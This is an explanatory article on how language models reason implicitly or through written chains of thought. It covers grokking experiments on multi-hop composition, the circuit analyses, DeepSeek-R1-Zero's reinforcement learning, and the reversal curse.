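# Implicit and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models: What Models Learn When They Answer Without Written Steps

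## Why language models learn to predict answers directly

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, its developers run it over trillions of words of web pages, books and code, adjusting its weights until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model can already answer many questions. Some questions take more than one step to answer. A model can work through those steps inside its layers and write only the answer, which researchers call implicit reasoning, or it can write the steps out before answering, which they call chain of thought (CoT).

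Language models mostly use implicit reasoning during pre-training. By contrast, the reasoning models that companies have sold since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Researchers disagree about how much implicit reasoning still matters and where the long written reasoning came from. Both disputes stem from how pre-training treats a single predicted word.

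### One prediction and its loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which every layer updates using the hidden states of the tokens before it. Running the input through all the layers once is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for each possible next token.

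A page of training data might contain the sentence "Barack's wife was born in 1964", an example from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). To predict "1964" from the words before it, a model has to combine two facts it has stored, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Wang and colleagues call these stored facts atomic facts, and the fact that follows from them an inferred fact. Michelle, who links the two atomic facts but isn't mentioned in the sentence, is the bridge entity.

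Pre-training scores the prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (Treat "1964" as a single token, though many models split it.) If the model gave 1964 a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If it gave 0.9, the loss is 0.1. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on the score of the correct token is proportional to $1-p$, so it is about ten times as strong in the bad case as in the good one.

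A model can lower its loss part of the way from 6.9 nats to 0.1 without identifying the wife. If it has learned only that an adult's birth year should follow, and spreads its probability evenly over sixty years, it gives 1964 a probability of 1/60, for a loss of 4.1 nats. If it has also learned Barack's birth year and that spouses tend to be close in age, it can narrow the range to perhaps ten years, which lowers the loss to 2.3. (The sixty and the ten are made up for illustration.) To lower the loss to 0.1, the model must either identify the wife, who is the bridge entity, or have memorized this sentence. Memorization is enough if the training data repeat the sentence often. But if no page has joined the two facts before, the model has to infer the answer within the forward pass, because the next token is already the answer. This is direct answer prediction, in which the model outputs the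 answer as the next token or tokens, with nothing written in between.

The loss on a document is the sum or average of the losses on its tokens. Most tokens take little or no inference to predict. For example, "in" is easy to predict after "Barack's wife was born". Training therefore puts some pressure on the model to learn multi-step inference, but the many easy predictions dilute it.

### Hidden steps and written steps

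Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, put both kinds of reasoning into one formula. Given an input $x$, the model $\pi_\theta$ first produces a trace of intermediate steps $z_1, \dots, z_M$ and then an answer $a$ that depends on both:

$$z_{1:M} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:M})$$

Reasoning is explicit when the model writes the trace as text, and implicit when the trace consists of hidden states and the model outputs only the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their notation is a simplification. In an ordinary transformer that answers in one forward pass, the input determines the hidden states, so they are not sampled. The survey also counts some engineered methods as implicit, such as adding special non-word tokens that let the model do more computation. The example of Barack's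 wife needs only the plain sense of the term, which is reaching a conclusion that takes several steps without writing any of them as text.

With a chain of thought, the model answers the same question by writing "Barack's wife is Michelle. Michelle was born in" before "1964". Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the bridge entity, Michelle, is already in the input when the model predicts the year. Each prediction therefore needs one atomic fact, while answering directly requires two at once.

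Written steps take time and computing power, as Li and colleagues note, and they commit the model to one line of reasoning, while hidden states can in principle represent several candidates at once. But a person can read a written chain and find the bad step. To find out whether a model that answered "1964" ever represented Michelle, researchers have to probe its hidden states. A trainer can also reward or correct each written step separately, whereas hidden steps receive only the training signal from the answer.

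### Why the direct answer is the default

The training loss compares a model's predictions with text that already exists. If the text reads "Barack Obama's wife was born in 1964", the target after "born in" is "1964". Any probability the model gives to another token at that position increases the loss, even if that token would begin a useful reasoning step such as "well, his wife is Michelle, so".

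Existing text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A biographer who writes that Barack's wife was born in 1964 does not also state that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, since readers don't need those steps. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that reasoning is implicit in almost all written text, for example in the steps that a proof skips between its lines, or in what two speakers assume about each other's minds. A model that learns to predict such text well has to supply the missing reasoning without seeing examples of it in the text.

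In the same paper, Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, thoughts between the tokens give no advantage over an optimal language model. Such a model already has the right distribution over strings, so it would reach the lowest possible loss without written thought. Thoughts help in practice because real models are far from optimal and do better when a hard computation is broken into smaller pieces. The pre-training objective therefore doesn't inherently reward written reasoning, only getting the next token right in one pass.

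Next-token prediction is also fast to train because the whole document is known in advance. The prediction at position 1,000 uses the true preceding tokens, so it doesn't have to wait for the model's output at position 999. One forward pass over a 2,000-token document yields a prediction and a loss at all 2,000 positions at once. This parallelism is a large part of what makes training on trillions of tokens affordable.

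Training would be much slower if the model wrote out a thought before every token. For a document of 2,000 tokens, or a few pages, thoughts of 100 tokens each would add up to 200,000 sampled tokens. If each thought can build on earlier ones, the model has to sample these tokens one after another, which takes over half an hour at 100 tokens per second.

Generating thoughts in parallel reduces the wait but not the number of tokens. In Quiet-STaR, each thought depends only on the text up to its own position and the earlier tokens of the same thought. The formula for the method in *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), a later variant, has the same restriction. The model can therefore generate all 2,000 thoughts at once, adding one token to each per round, which cuts the number of sequential steps from 200,000 to 100. It still samples 200,000 tokens, and Zelikman and colleagues multiply that figure by drawing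 several thoughts at each position to compare them. Parallel generation also prevents the thought at position 301 from using a good idea in the thought at position 300.

DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the best-documented reasoning experiment, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Generating a hundred thought tokens before each of those would add about 1.5 quadrillion tokens. Researchers have tried ways to add thinking to pre-training that use less compute, but ordinary pre-training doesn't include it.

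### Text that does contain the steps

Models are trained on some written reasoning even before reinforcement learning, because the web is full of worked solutions, such as textbook exercises, forum answers that derive a result line by line, and commented code. Wang and colleagues come close to denying this when they write that explicit reasoning steps "are not available during large-scale (pre-)training". Their statement is true of the sentence about Barack's wife and most sentences like it, but not of the web as a whole.

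On such pages the ordinary loss trains the model to write steps, because the steps are the next tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the pre-training data of DeepSeek-V3 contain a substantial amount of mathematics and code, so the base model has seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". DeepSeek says it used only plain web pages and e-books, with no deliberately synthetic text, but found that some of the pages contain many answers that OpenAI's models had generated. The base model may therefore have picked up habits from other language models. Developers have since put far more text of this kind into mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on selected data.

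Even within a worked solution, the model predicts each token directly. The writer of a solution chooses how large the steps are, and the model must infer whatever happens between them without writing it out. People also normally leave their failed attempts out of the solutions they write. DeepSeek-AI observes that the answers people write for fine-tuning, which a language model is trained to imitate, often omit explicit reflection and verification. Web text is probably similar, in which case pre-training data contains many short chains of thought and rather few long ones with self-correction.

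During pre-training, a model learns to write steps where authors wrote them and to omit them elsewhere. Whether it answers directly by default therefore depends on how much of the training text includes steps.

### Yu Su's three reasons

In spring 2025, Yu Su of Ohio State University, a co-author of the paper by Wang and colleagues, discussed why it matters what models can do without written steps, even though they can write them out. He was giving a guest lecture in Berkeley's Advanced Large Language Model Agents course. The course notes, *Advanced LLM Agents MOOC* (2025), show that he used Barack's wife as an example there too. Two other sets of notes, *On reasoning, memory, and planning of language agents* (May 2025) and datahacker.rs' *LLM_log #020*, record three reasons for studying this.

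Language models learn to reason implicitly by default during pre-training. When developers later use prompts or reinforcement learning, they start with a network that acquired its abilities by predicting the next token directly. Wang and colleagues make the same argument, which is mostly sound, although they overstate the point about worked solutions.

Su's next reason is the larger claim that implicit reasoning governs how well a model acquires structured representations of facts and rules. If a model cannot combine the two atomic facts about Michelle on its own, it has to store "Barack's wife, born 1964" as a separate item to predict the sentence about Barack's wife. The weights then hold three items when two and a rule would be enough. If a developer later corrects Michelle's birth year, the third item keeps the old value. The model also cannot answer the same question about a couple whose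 facts never appeared together in training. Wang and colleagues list these consequences in general terms: redundant storage, difficulty passing on updates, and a barrier to systematic generalisation, which means applying a learned rule to facts that never appeared in any training example of that rule.

datahacker.rs goes further and states that no amount of clever prompting will fully recover what a model failed to learn in this way. That may well be the note-taker's own gloss. Wang and colleagues are more careful and grant that written steps improve performance. A model that can recall each fact about Michelle separately can often be saved by writing the first one down. What prompting leaves untouched is the way the weights store the facts, and Su's reason is about storage.

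The remaining reason concerns reinforcement learning. On this view, a capable base model already has a stock of basic reasoning constructs. The May 2025 notes give self-reflection and analogical reasoning as examples. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to combine these constructs well and to keep trying, but does not add new ones. datahacker.rs presents this as a hypothesis, and it should be treated as one, since the experiments of Wang and colleagues involve no reinforcement learning and cannot settle it.

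The argument also shifts between two kinds of reasoning. Composing two facts about Michelle inside a forward pass is implicit reasoning in the strict sense. Reasoning models self-reflect in writing, by producing a line and then another that questions it. A base model could have learned this habit from forum posts in which people correct themselves, so it need not depend on implicit reasoning. Su may be right that reinforcement learning recombines what the model learned in pre-training, but that could still be mostly patterns of written text rather than implicit reasoning.

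### From base model to reasoning model

Developers turn a base model into a reasoning model mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares the final answer with the known one (or runs the code against tests), and training makes successful attempts more likely. Unlike pre-training, RLVR doesn't train the model to predict existing text, so the model's intermediate steps don't have to match what a human wrote.

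GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the RLVR algorithm that DeepSeek used. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each one against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and its advantage, $A_i$, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If four of sixteen attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group gives no information about correctness, so the model can learn only from problems it already solves sometimes.

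That last property is why researchers track pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%, since 0.99 to the power of 256 is roughly 0.08. Training that made those rare successes routine would greatly increase pass@1 but could raise pass@256 by at most 8 percentage points. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the debate as whether RLVR improves reasoning ability or only makes sampling more efficient.

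That debate centres on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek announced in January 2025 and whose weights it released. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, emphasises that the model's training consisted only of pre-training and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started with the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked answers, because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model tries. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and, separately, for keeping to the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

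On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote over several attempts, it reached 86.7%. Some sources, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), report 71.0% for a single attempt, which comes from the first version of DeepSeek's paper. The 77.9% figure comes from a later revision.

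Meanwhile, the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and began to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach, although the reward had no term for length or checking. At one stage of training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. Long chains of thought like these are now typical of reasoning models.

Some of this behavior came from the training setup rather than arising spontaneously. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering and enforced that order with a format reward, so the model did not have to learn that writing steps is worthwhile. The length and content of the steps did change during training. DeepSeek also limited response length, and raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at training step 8,200. The paper reports a marked jump in both accuracy and response length at that step and attributes it to the higher limit, so part of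 the rise came from a setting the engineers changed.

DeepSeek-AI itself gives two different explanations. In the main text, it describes a model that, given the right incentives, "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". In the appendix, it says that the base model can produce plausible candidate solutions because it saw reasoning traces in pre-training, and that reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones and improve them.

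## The case that implicit reasoning decides how knowledge is stored

Su's claim about storage comes from his paper with Wang and colleagues, who tested it on small transformers they trained from scratch on invented facts. In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, their slides for the paper, Wang, Yue and colleagues make the claim most strongly, writing that implicit reasoning "fundamentally determines" how well a model organises what it learns.

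A model that stores inferred facts separately needs another entry for each route to the same fact. Suppose the training text gives Michelle's birth year using twenty descriptions of her, such as Barack's wife, Malia's mother and Craig's sister. A model that can't combine facts has to store the year twenty more times, and correcting the year stored under her name leaves those twenty entries out of date.

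### An invented world with one rule

When a model is trained on the web, it is hard to check whether some page had already joined two facts. Wang and colleagues therefore generated a random knowledge graph, which is a set of entities linked by named relations. Their main version has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 atomic facts, each with a different relation and a randomly chosen entity as its object, for a total of 40,000. An atomic fact has the form (Barack, wife, Michelle), but with arbitrary tokens in place of the names.

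This world has one rule, two-hop composition:

$$(h, r_1, b) \wedge (b, r_2, t) \implies (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

Here $h$ is the head entity, $b$ the bridge entity and $t$ the tail entity. The rule takes (Barack, wife, Michelle) and (Michelle, born in, 1964) and yields (Barack, wife, born in, 1964). The first hop goes from Barack to Michelle, and the second goes from Michelle to 1964. The model reads $h$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ and must produce $t$ as the next token.

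Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the atomic facts, or 2,000, as out-of-distribution facts. The other 38,000 are in-distribution. The model trains on all 40,000 atomic facts and on a random portion of the inferred facts that follow from the in-distribution ones. It then takes two tests:

- The in-distribution test uses inferred facts that the training set left out. The model has seen their atomic facts in other combinations.
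- The out-of-distribution test uses inferred facts that follow from the 2,000 atomic facts set aside. The model has seen these atomic facts only as isolated statements, so passing requires systematic generalisation.

The experimenters also varied $\phi$, the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in training. Every entity has 20 facts, so each atomic fact can be followed by 20 others, and the graph allows 800,000 inferred facts in all. About 720,000 of them use only in-distribution facts, which caps $\phi$ at about 19. When $\phi$ is 7.2, the model trains on 273,600 inferred facts, a little under 40% of those 720,000.

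### Generalisation long after the data are fitted

The model was an 8-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. At a ratio of 7.2, it exceeded 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on the in-distribution test had not risen above 9.2% by then. A developer who stopped training at that point would have concluded that the model had memorized its data and learned almost nothing about the rule.

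Wang and colleagues kept training the model after it had fit its training data. Accuracy on the in-distribution test rose to nearly 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many as the model had needed to fit the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

The speed of grokking depended on the ratio. When Wang and colleagues held the ratio at 9.0 and varied the amount of data by changing the number of entities, the gap between fitting the training data and generalising stayed much the same. Raising the ratio shrank the gap, and at a ratio of 18 the model scored 96.7% on unseen in-distribution facts before it had finished fitting the training data. Earlier work had proposed that a model starts to generalise once the training set passes a critical size.

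That last figure is in tension with the paper's claim that transformers acquire implicit reasoning "only through grokking". If the training data contain nearly every possible inference, prolonged training is unnecessary. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) goes further and disputes that grokking and the general solution are intrinsically linked. It reports that a model trained on enough atomic and compositional examples can reach the general solution without prolonged training, and that a model that has grokked does not necessarily use that solution.

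### How the model looks up two facts in sequence

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out what changes during grokking in models trained at a ratio of 9.0. A transformer normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into scores for the next token. One of the methods, the logit lens, applies the same conversion to a hidden state from a middle layer and reads off the highest-scoring token. If that token is "Michelle" for the layer-5 state at "wife", the model represents Michelle there, though it may not use that representation to find the answer.

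Causal tracing tests whether the model uses a given hidden state:

1. Run the model on "Barack, wife, born in" and record its hidden states.
2. Run it again with one token changed, say "mother" for "wife", so that the model gives a different answer.
3. Repeat the original run, but overwrite one hidden state with its counterpart from the changed run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

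If the top prediction changes, the answer depended on that state. The share of examples in which this happens is the state's causal strength.

The researchers used these methods to trace a circuit, the set of internal states and connections that carries out the computation. In the lower layers, up to layer 5, the model looks up the first hop and puts Michelle into the hidden state at "wife", while the hidden state at "born in" keeps the relation. The upper layers, from 5 to 8, combine Michelle with "born in" and look up 1964.

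Before grokking, Michelle was already readable from the model's state at layer 5. But replacing that state had little effect on the answer, so the model was probably mapping the three input tokens directly to 1964. During grokking, that state's causal effect on the answer grew much stronger.

The circuit also explains the failure on the out-of-distribution test. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot look up a fact stored only in the lower layers. For the second hop, the model needs another copy of (Michelle, born in, 1964) in the upper layers. Training creates that copy only if some example uses the fact as a second hop, and none does for the 2,000 facts set aside. In these cases the model still finds the right bridge entity, as Wang and colleagues confirmed, but it fails at the next lookup.

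When the upper layers were made to share weights with the lower ones, the model began to pass the out-of-distribution test, though slowly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) improved accuracy, but not to 100%, with a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. It also describes earlier work on this dataset in which training on written bridge entities raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The two-copy account predicts this last result, because once Michelle's name is in the input, the lower layers can look up her birth year.

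The need for two copies weakens the claim about updates. If a developer corrects Michelle's birth year by training on that atomic fact alone, the lower copy should change but the upper copy should keep the old year. Wang and colleagues did not test updates, so this is only a prediction from their circuit. If it is right, implicit reasoning in an ordinary transformer leaves one stale entry instead of twenty, and the model will still give the old year when asked for the birth year of Barack's wife.

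### Why memorized answers give way to the rule

A model can fit the training data with a memorizing circuit, which stores every atomic and inferred fact separately. It can also use a generalizing circuit, which stores the atomic facts in the lower layers and stores those that serve as second hops again in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues use the number of facts each circuit must store as a stand-in for its complexity. They did not measure how much weight each circuit takes up.

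For their graph the count goes as follows, leaving out the 2,000 out-of-distribution facts, which the model has to store either way.

| Ratio | Inferred facts in training | Facts stored by memorizing | Facts stored by the general circuit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19,000 | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 174,800 | 76,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 311,600 | 76,000 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 722,000 | 76,000 |

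The general circuit stores at most two copies of each of the 38,000 facts, however many inferences the training data contain. When there are 7.2 inferred facts for each of those facts, memorizing takes about four times as much storage. When the ratio is 0.5, the general circuit may save nothing, because each of the 19,000 inferred facts could require a second copy of a different fact.

The model has room for 311,600 separate facts, because it fits them all within 14,000 steps. A shortage of space therefore can't explain why it moves towards the smaller circuit. Wang and colleagues point mainly to weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At their learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies every weight by 0.99999, so a weight lasts only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. Over 14,000 steps, decay removes about 13%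 of an idle weight. Over 700,000 steps, it removes about 99.9% if the learning rate stays constant.

Weight decay is therefore too slow to matter while the model is first fitting its data. It starts to matter later, when the loss is close to zero and either circuit gives the right answers. The weights that hold one memorized answer help with only one training example, while at a ratio of 7.2, the upper copy of an atomic fact helps with about seven. The general circuit can therefore keep the loss low with less total weight, so training gradually shifts the model toward it. As this account predicts, Wang and colleagues found that more weight decay sped up grokking and less slowed it down.

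On this evidence, it is a little misleading to say that implicit reasoning "determines" how a model stores facts, because the circuit that combines facts and the compact store are the same thing described in two ways. Whether a model develops this circuit depends on the training data, above all on how many inferences the text contains for each fact, and on the length of training and the weight decay.

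### Comparing two facts needs only one copy

Wang and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older from their ages. The data covered 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and each attribute took one of 20 ordered values. As before, they kept some of the atomic facts (10% here) out of all the training comparisons. The model again generalised long after fitting its training data, but this time it also succeeded on the out-of-distribution test.

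Comparison, like composition, uses two stored facts, but the model doesn't need Barack's age to look up Michelle's. It retrieves both values in the lower layers at the same time, and the upper layers compare them and choose between "younger", "the same age" and "older". All the attribute values can therefore stay in the lower layers, and the model can retrieve a value it has never used in a comparison just like any other. In composition, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so it happens in upper layers that may not hold the fact.

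Transformers can apply a rule systematically when the lookups run in parallel, but when one lookup depends on another, they apply it only to facts that training has already placed in the right layers. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that transformers can or cannot reason implicitly.

### Which facts work as a second hop

The out-of-distribution test for composition drew the facts for both hops from the out-of-distribution set. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the hops separately and found three stages of learning. The model first memorized its training data. Then it learned to answer unseen questions whose two facts both came from the in-distribution set. Much later, it learned to answer questions that began with an out-of-distribution fact and ended with an in-distribution one, but it never learned to answer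 those that ended with an out-of-distribution fact.

To test this, the researchers removed every training question that used particular facts as a second hop, while leaving the same facts in other roles. The model then failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts as second hops, and its other answers were no worse. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable earlier. The two-copy account predicts these results, which come from the model's answers rather than its hidden states. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) adds evidence by presenting atomic facts to the model in a format that matches their position in a second hop. It reports that the model can then combine facts it has seen only in isolation.

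Ye and colleagues also found that a model trained only on two-hop questions, without atomic facts, still learned to answer new ones, though it took longer. In another run, they removed some atomic facts but kept two-hop questions that depended on them, and the model could then state the missing facts. In the running example, it had never read that Barack's wife is Michelle, but it worked this out from what it had read about Barack's wife and about Michelle. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that implicit reasoning goes with well-organised knowledge.

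They then looked at how the model represents a bridge entity across questions. In one test, they copied the entity's hidden state from one question into another. If the state for Michelle from "Barack's wife was born in" is reusable, inserting it into a question about where someone else's teacher lives should make the model answer with the place where Michelle lives. This almost never worked during the memorization stage, but it worked once the model had begun to generalize.

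Ye and colleagues explain the change by measuring the cosine similarity between hidden states, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. While the model is memorizing, the states for Michelle reached from Barack and from Malia are scattered. By the second stage they form a tight cluster, and in the third stage states from out-of-distribution facts join it. The upper layers can then process all these states the same way.

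The logit lens does not detect this. It already identified 92.1% of the in-distribution bridge entities during the memorization stage, when the model could not yet use them, which explains why Wang and colleagues could read the bridge entity before grokking. The hidden state at "wife" depends only on the tokens up to that point, so it is the same whether the sentence ends with "Michelle" or continues with "born in". Training on the atomic fact therefore makes "Michelle" readable there, whether or not the upper layers use it.

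Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, because in larger models and on three-hop questions the clusters formed well before accuracy rose. The evidence that it is necessary is mostly that clustering and accuracy rose together. The third stage is also fragile, since it appeared when 80% of the atomic facts were in-distribution but not at 50% or 30%. Ye and colleagues call success at this stage illusory, because it depends on hidden states that atomic facts and two-hop questions happen to share. That seems too harsh, since a well-organised store would use one representation of Michelle for both.

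### Longer chains need far more data

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to three and four hops, again with small GPT-2-style models. Its larger dataset arranges 500 entities in five tiers, with 20 relations leading from each entity to the tier above. Every question starts from one of the 100 entities in the bottom tier and asks, for instance, who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. The test questions were held out of the training set at random, so they test in-distribution generalisation.

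The models reached over 94% accuracy at every length, given enough training questions:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions at which the model succeeded | Share of those possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (the smallest number tried) | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many questions, the three-hop model scored 4.9% and the four-hop model 6.3%, so the change from failure to success is abrupt. Each additional hop multiplied the required data by about ten and the number of possible questions by twenty, so the model needed a smaller share of the possible questions each time. This does little to help in pre-training, because people seldom write sentences that compress four facts into one.

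The large data requirement comes mostly from the number of possible relation combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, a model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. A model also needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, instead of 2 million, when it trained on two-hop questions first and then moved on to three and four hops. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less.

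Longer chains also use more layers. When the researchers replaced hidden states in a four-hop model, changing the first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, the next one mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later ones mattered higher up. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ for $k$ hops:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the width of the hidden state, and $H$ the number of attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens. The proof covers the worst case over possible sets of relations, and assumes that where the heads look does not depend on the starting entity.

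The bound grows in proportion to $k$, but it is extremely loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only for questions with more than a million hops. The practical case for depth therefore depends on the experiments, which show that trained models look up one entity after another through the layers but don't settle whether models could use the same layers more efficiently.

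### Facts that work in only one direction

Stored knowledge can be fragmented even when a question needs only one fact. A language model that has learned in training that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone does badly when asked for Mary Stone's husband. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) traced it to how transformers represent entities.

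They trained transformers on pairs of facts that reverse each other, such as "wife of" and "husband of". For a separate set of entities, the training data included only one direction, and the model had to supply the other. When every entity had its own dedicated vector, ordinary transformers learned the rule. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right entity always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. These are the best scores over all the saved checkpoints, so they somewhat overstate performance. When the entities instead had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

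Wang and Sun propose two causes, one of which is inconsistency. The model forms its representation of Mary Stone in the lower layers when it reads her name and in the upper layers when it predicts her name, and ordinary training doesn't link the two representations. This resembles the two-hop problem, where the model can't use a fact stored in the lower layers when it needs that fact in the upper ones.

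The other proposed cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another with a similar name. Suppose that two names activate the units of a layer in patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the layer turns these patterns into representations $a$ and $b$. After one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the first representation changes by

$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\, (\alpha^{T}\beta)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

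where $L$ is now the loss. The first term is the update that $a$ needs. The second term comes from $b$, and its size depends on how far the two patterns overlap. A lesson about Mary Stone therefore also changes what the model has stored about Mary Stein.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun had the model predict the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, which forces the two representations of Mary Stone to match. The mean reciprocal rank rose to 0.86 in the shallowest model but only to 0.23 in the deepest, as expected if entanglement builds up through the layers. Adding a memory layer that keeps entities apart improved the results considerably. The fix requires knowing in advance where the entities are in the text, and Wang and Sun acknowledge that they tailored it to this one task.

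Other researchers have reduced the reversal curse by adding reversed sentences to the training data. Wang and Sun object that this sidesteps the problem, because the model still stores the two directions separately. Their objection matters to anyone who thinks models should organise knowledge compactly, but it may not matter to a developer who only wants correct answers.

### Searching a large set of facts

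Wang and colleagues also argued that knowledge in the weights can support reasoning that a model cannot do by reading the facts in its prompt. They tested this by extending the comparison task so that the model never learns the ages of the two people in the question, only how they compare with other people. If Ann is older than Carl, who is 40, and Ben is younger than Dora, who is 35, then Ann must be older than Ben. Carl and Dora are hard to find because each person in the question appears in more than 50 facts and each useful intermediary in more than 900.

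A small transformer trained on the facts until it grokked scored 99.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in their prompts, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, where random guessing gives 33.3%. Asking them to reason in writing lowered their scores. Gemini often searched for a while and then concluded that the answer could not be determined, which counted as wrong. When researchers examined the small transformer's internals, they found that it had worked out most of the missing ages, although it had never been trained to give them.

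These results are from 2024, and the comparison was uneven. The small model had trained at length on these facts, while the large models had to process up to about 28,000 shuffled sentences at once. In 2025, Wang and Sun tested a related task, with chains of additions hidden among 400 to 6,500 facts. Their specially designed model beat OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its lead grew with the number of facts. Ordinary transformers trained on the same facts failed.

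We can't infer much from either test about models released since then. A short program could also solve either task almost instantly, so a model that can write and run code would not need to store the facts in its weights. The finding about the small transformer still holds. It filled in facts it had not been given, because those facts made the rest of its knowledge fit together.

### Whether the results carry over to real models

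One objection, which the researchers have partly answered, is that these are small models learning meaningless facts. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, which needed fewer training steps, and with two-token names, which delayed generalisation but did not prevent it. Yao and colleagues found the same need for large amounts of data in models with up to 770 million parameters and in a pretrained GPT-2. All of these models are still far smaller than current language models, and Ye and colleagues describe their own findings as preliminary guidance on how large language models reason.

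The length of training is a more serious difference. At 512 examples per step, the model in the main experiment had gone through its training set about 23 times when it fitted the data, and more than 1,100 times when it generalised. Pre-training usually goes through most of its text only once or a few times. But the web repeats well-known facts in thousands of different sentences, so a large model may see Michelle's birth year as often as the small transformer saw its invented facts. It will see an obscure person's birth year far less often.

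Real text may also contain too few inferences. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) put the ratio of inferred to atomic facts at about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia. They also derived that, for two-hop questions in random graphs, this ratio cannot exceed the average number of facts per entity. The invented graph had 20 facts per entity, while real collections of facts are usually much sparser.

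To fix this, they had a language model generate more facts and questions, some of them false. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they went from 120 atomic and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 and 8,000, or 8 inferred facts per atomic fact. For composition, they went from 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000, or 6.25 inferred facts per atomic fact. They then trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch for up to 300,000 steps.

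| Task | In-distribution accuracy after augmentation | Out-of-distribution accuracy before augmentation | Out-of-distribution accuracy after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 59% | 96% |
| Composition | 93% | 3% | 7% |

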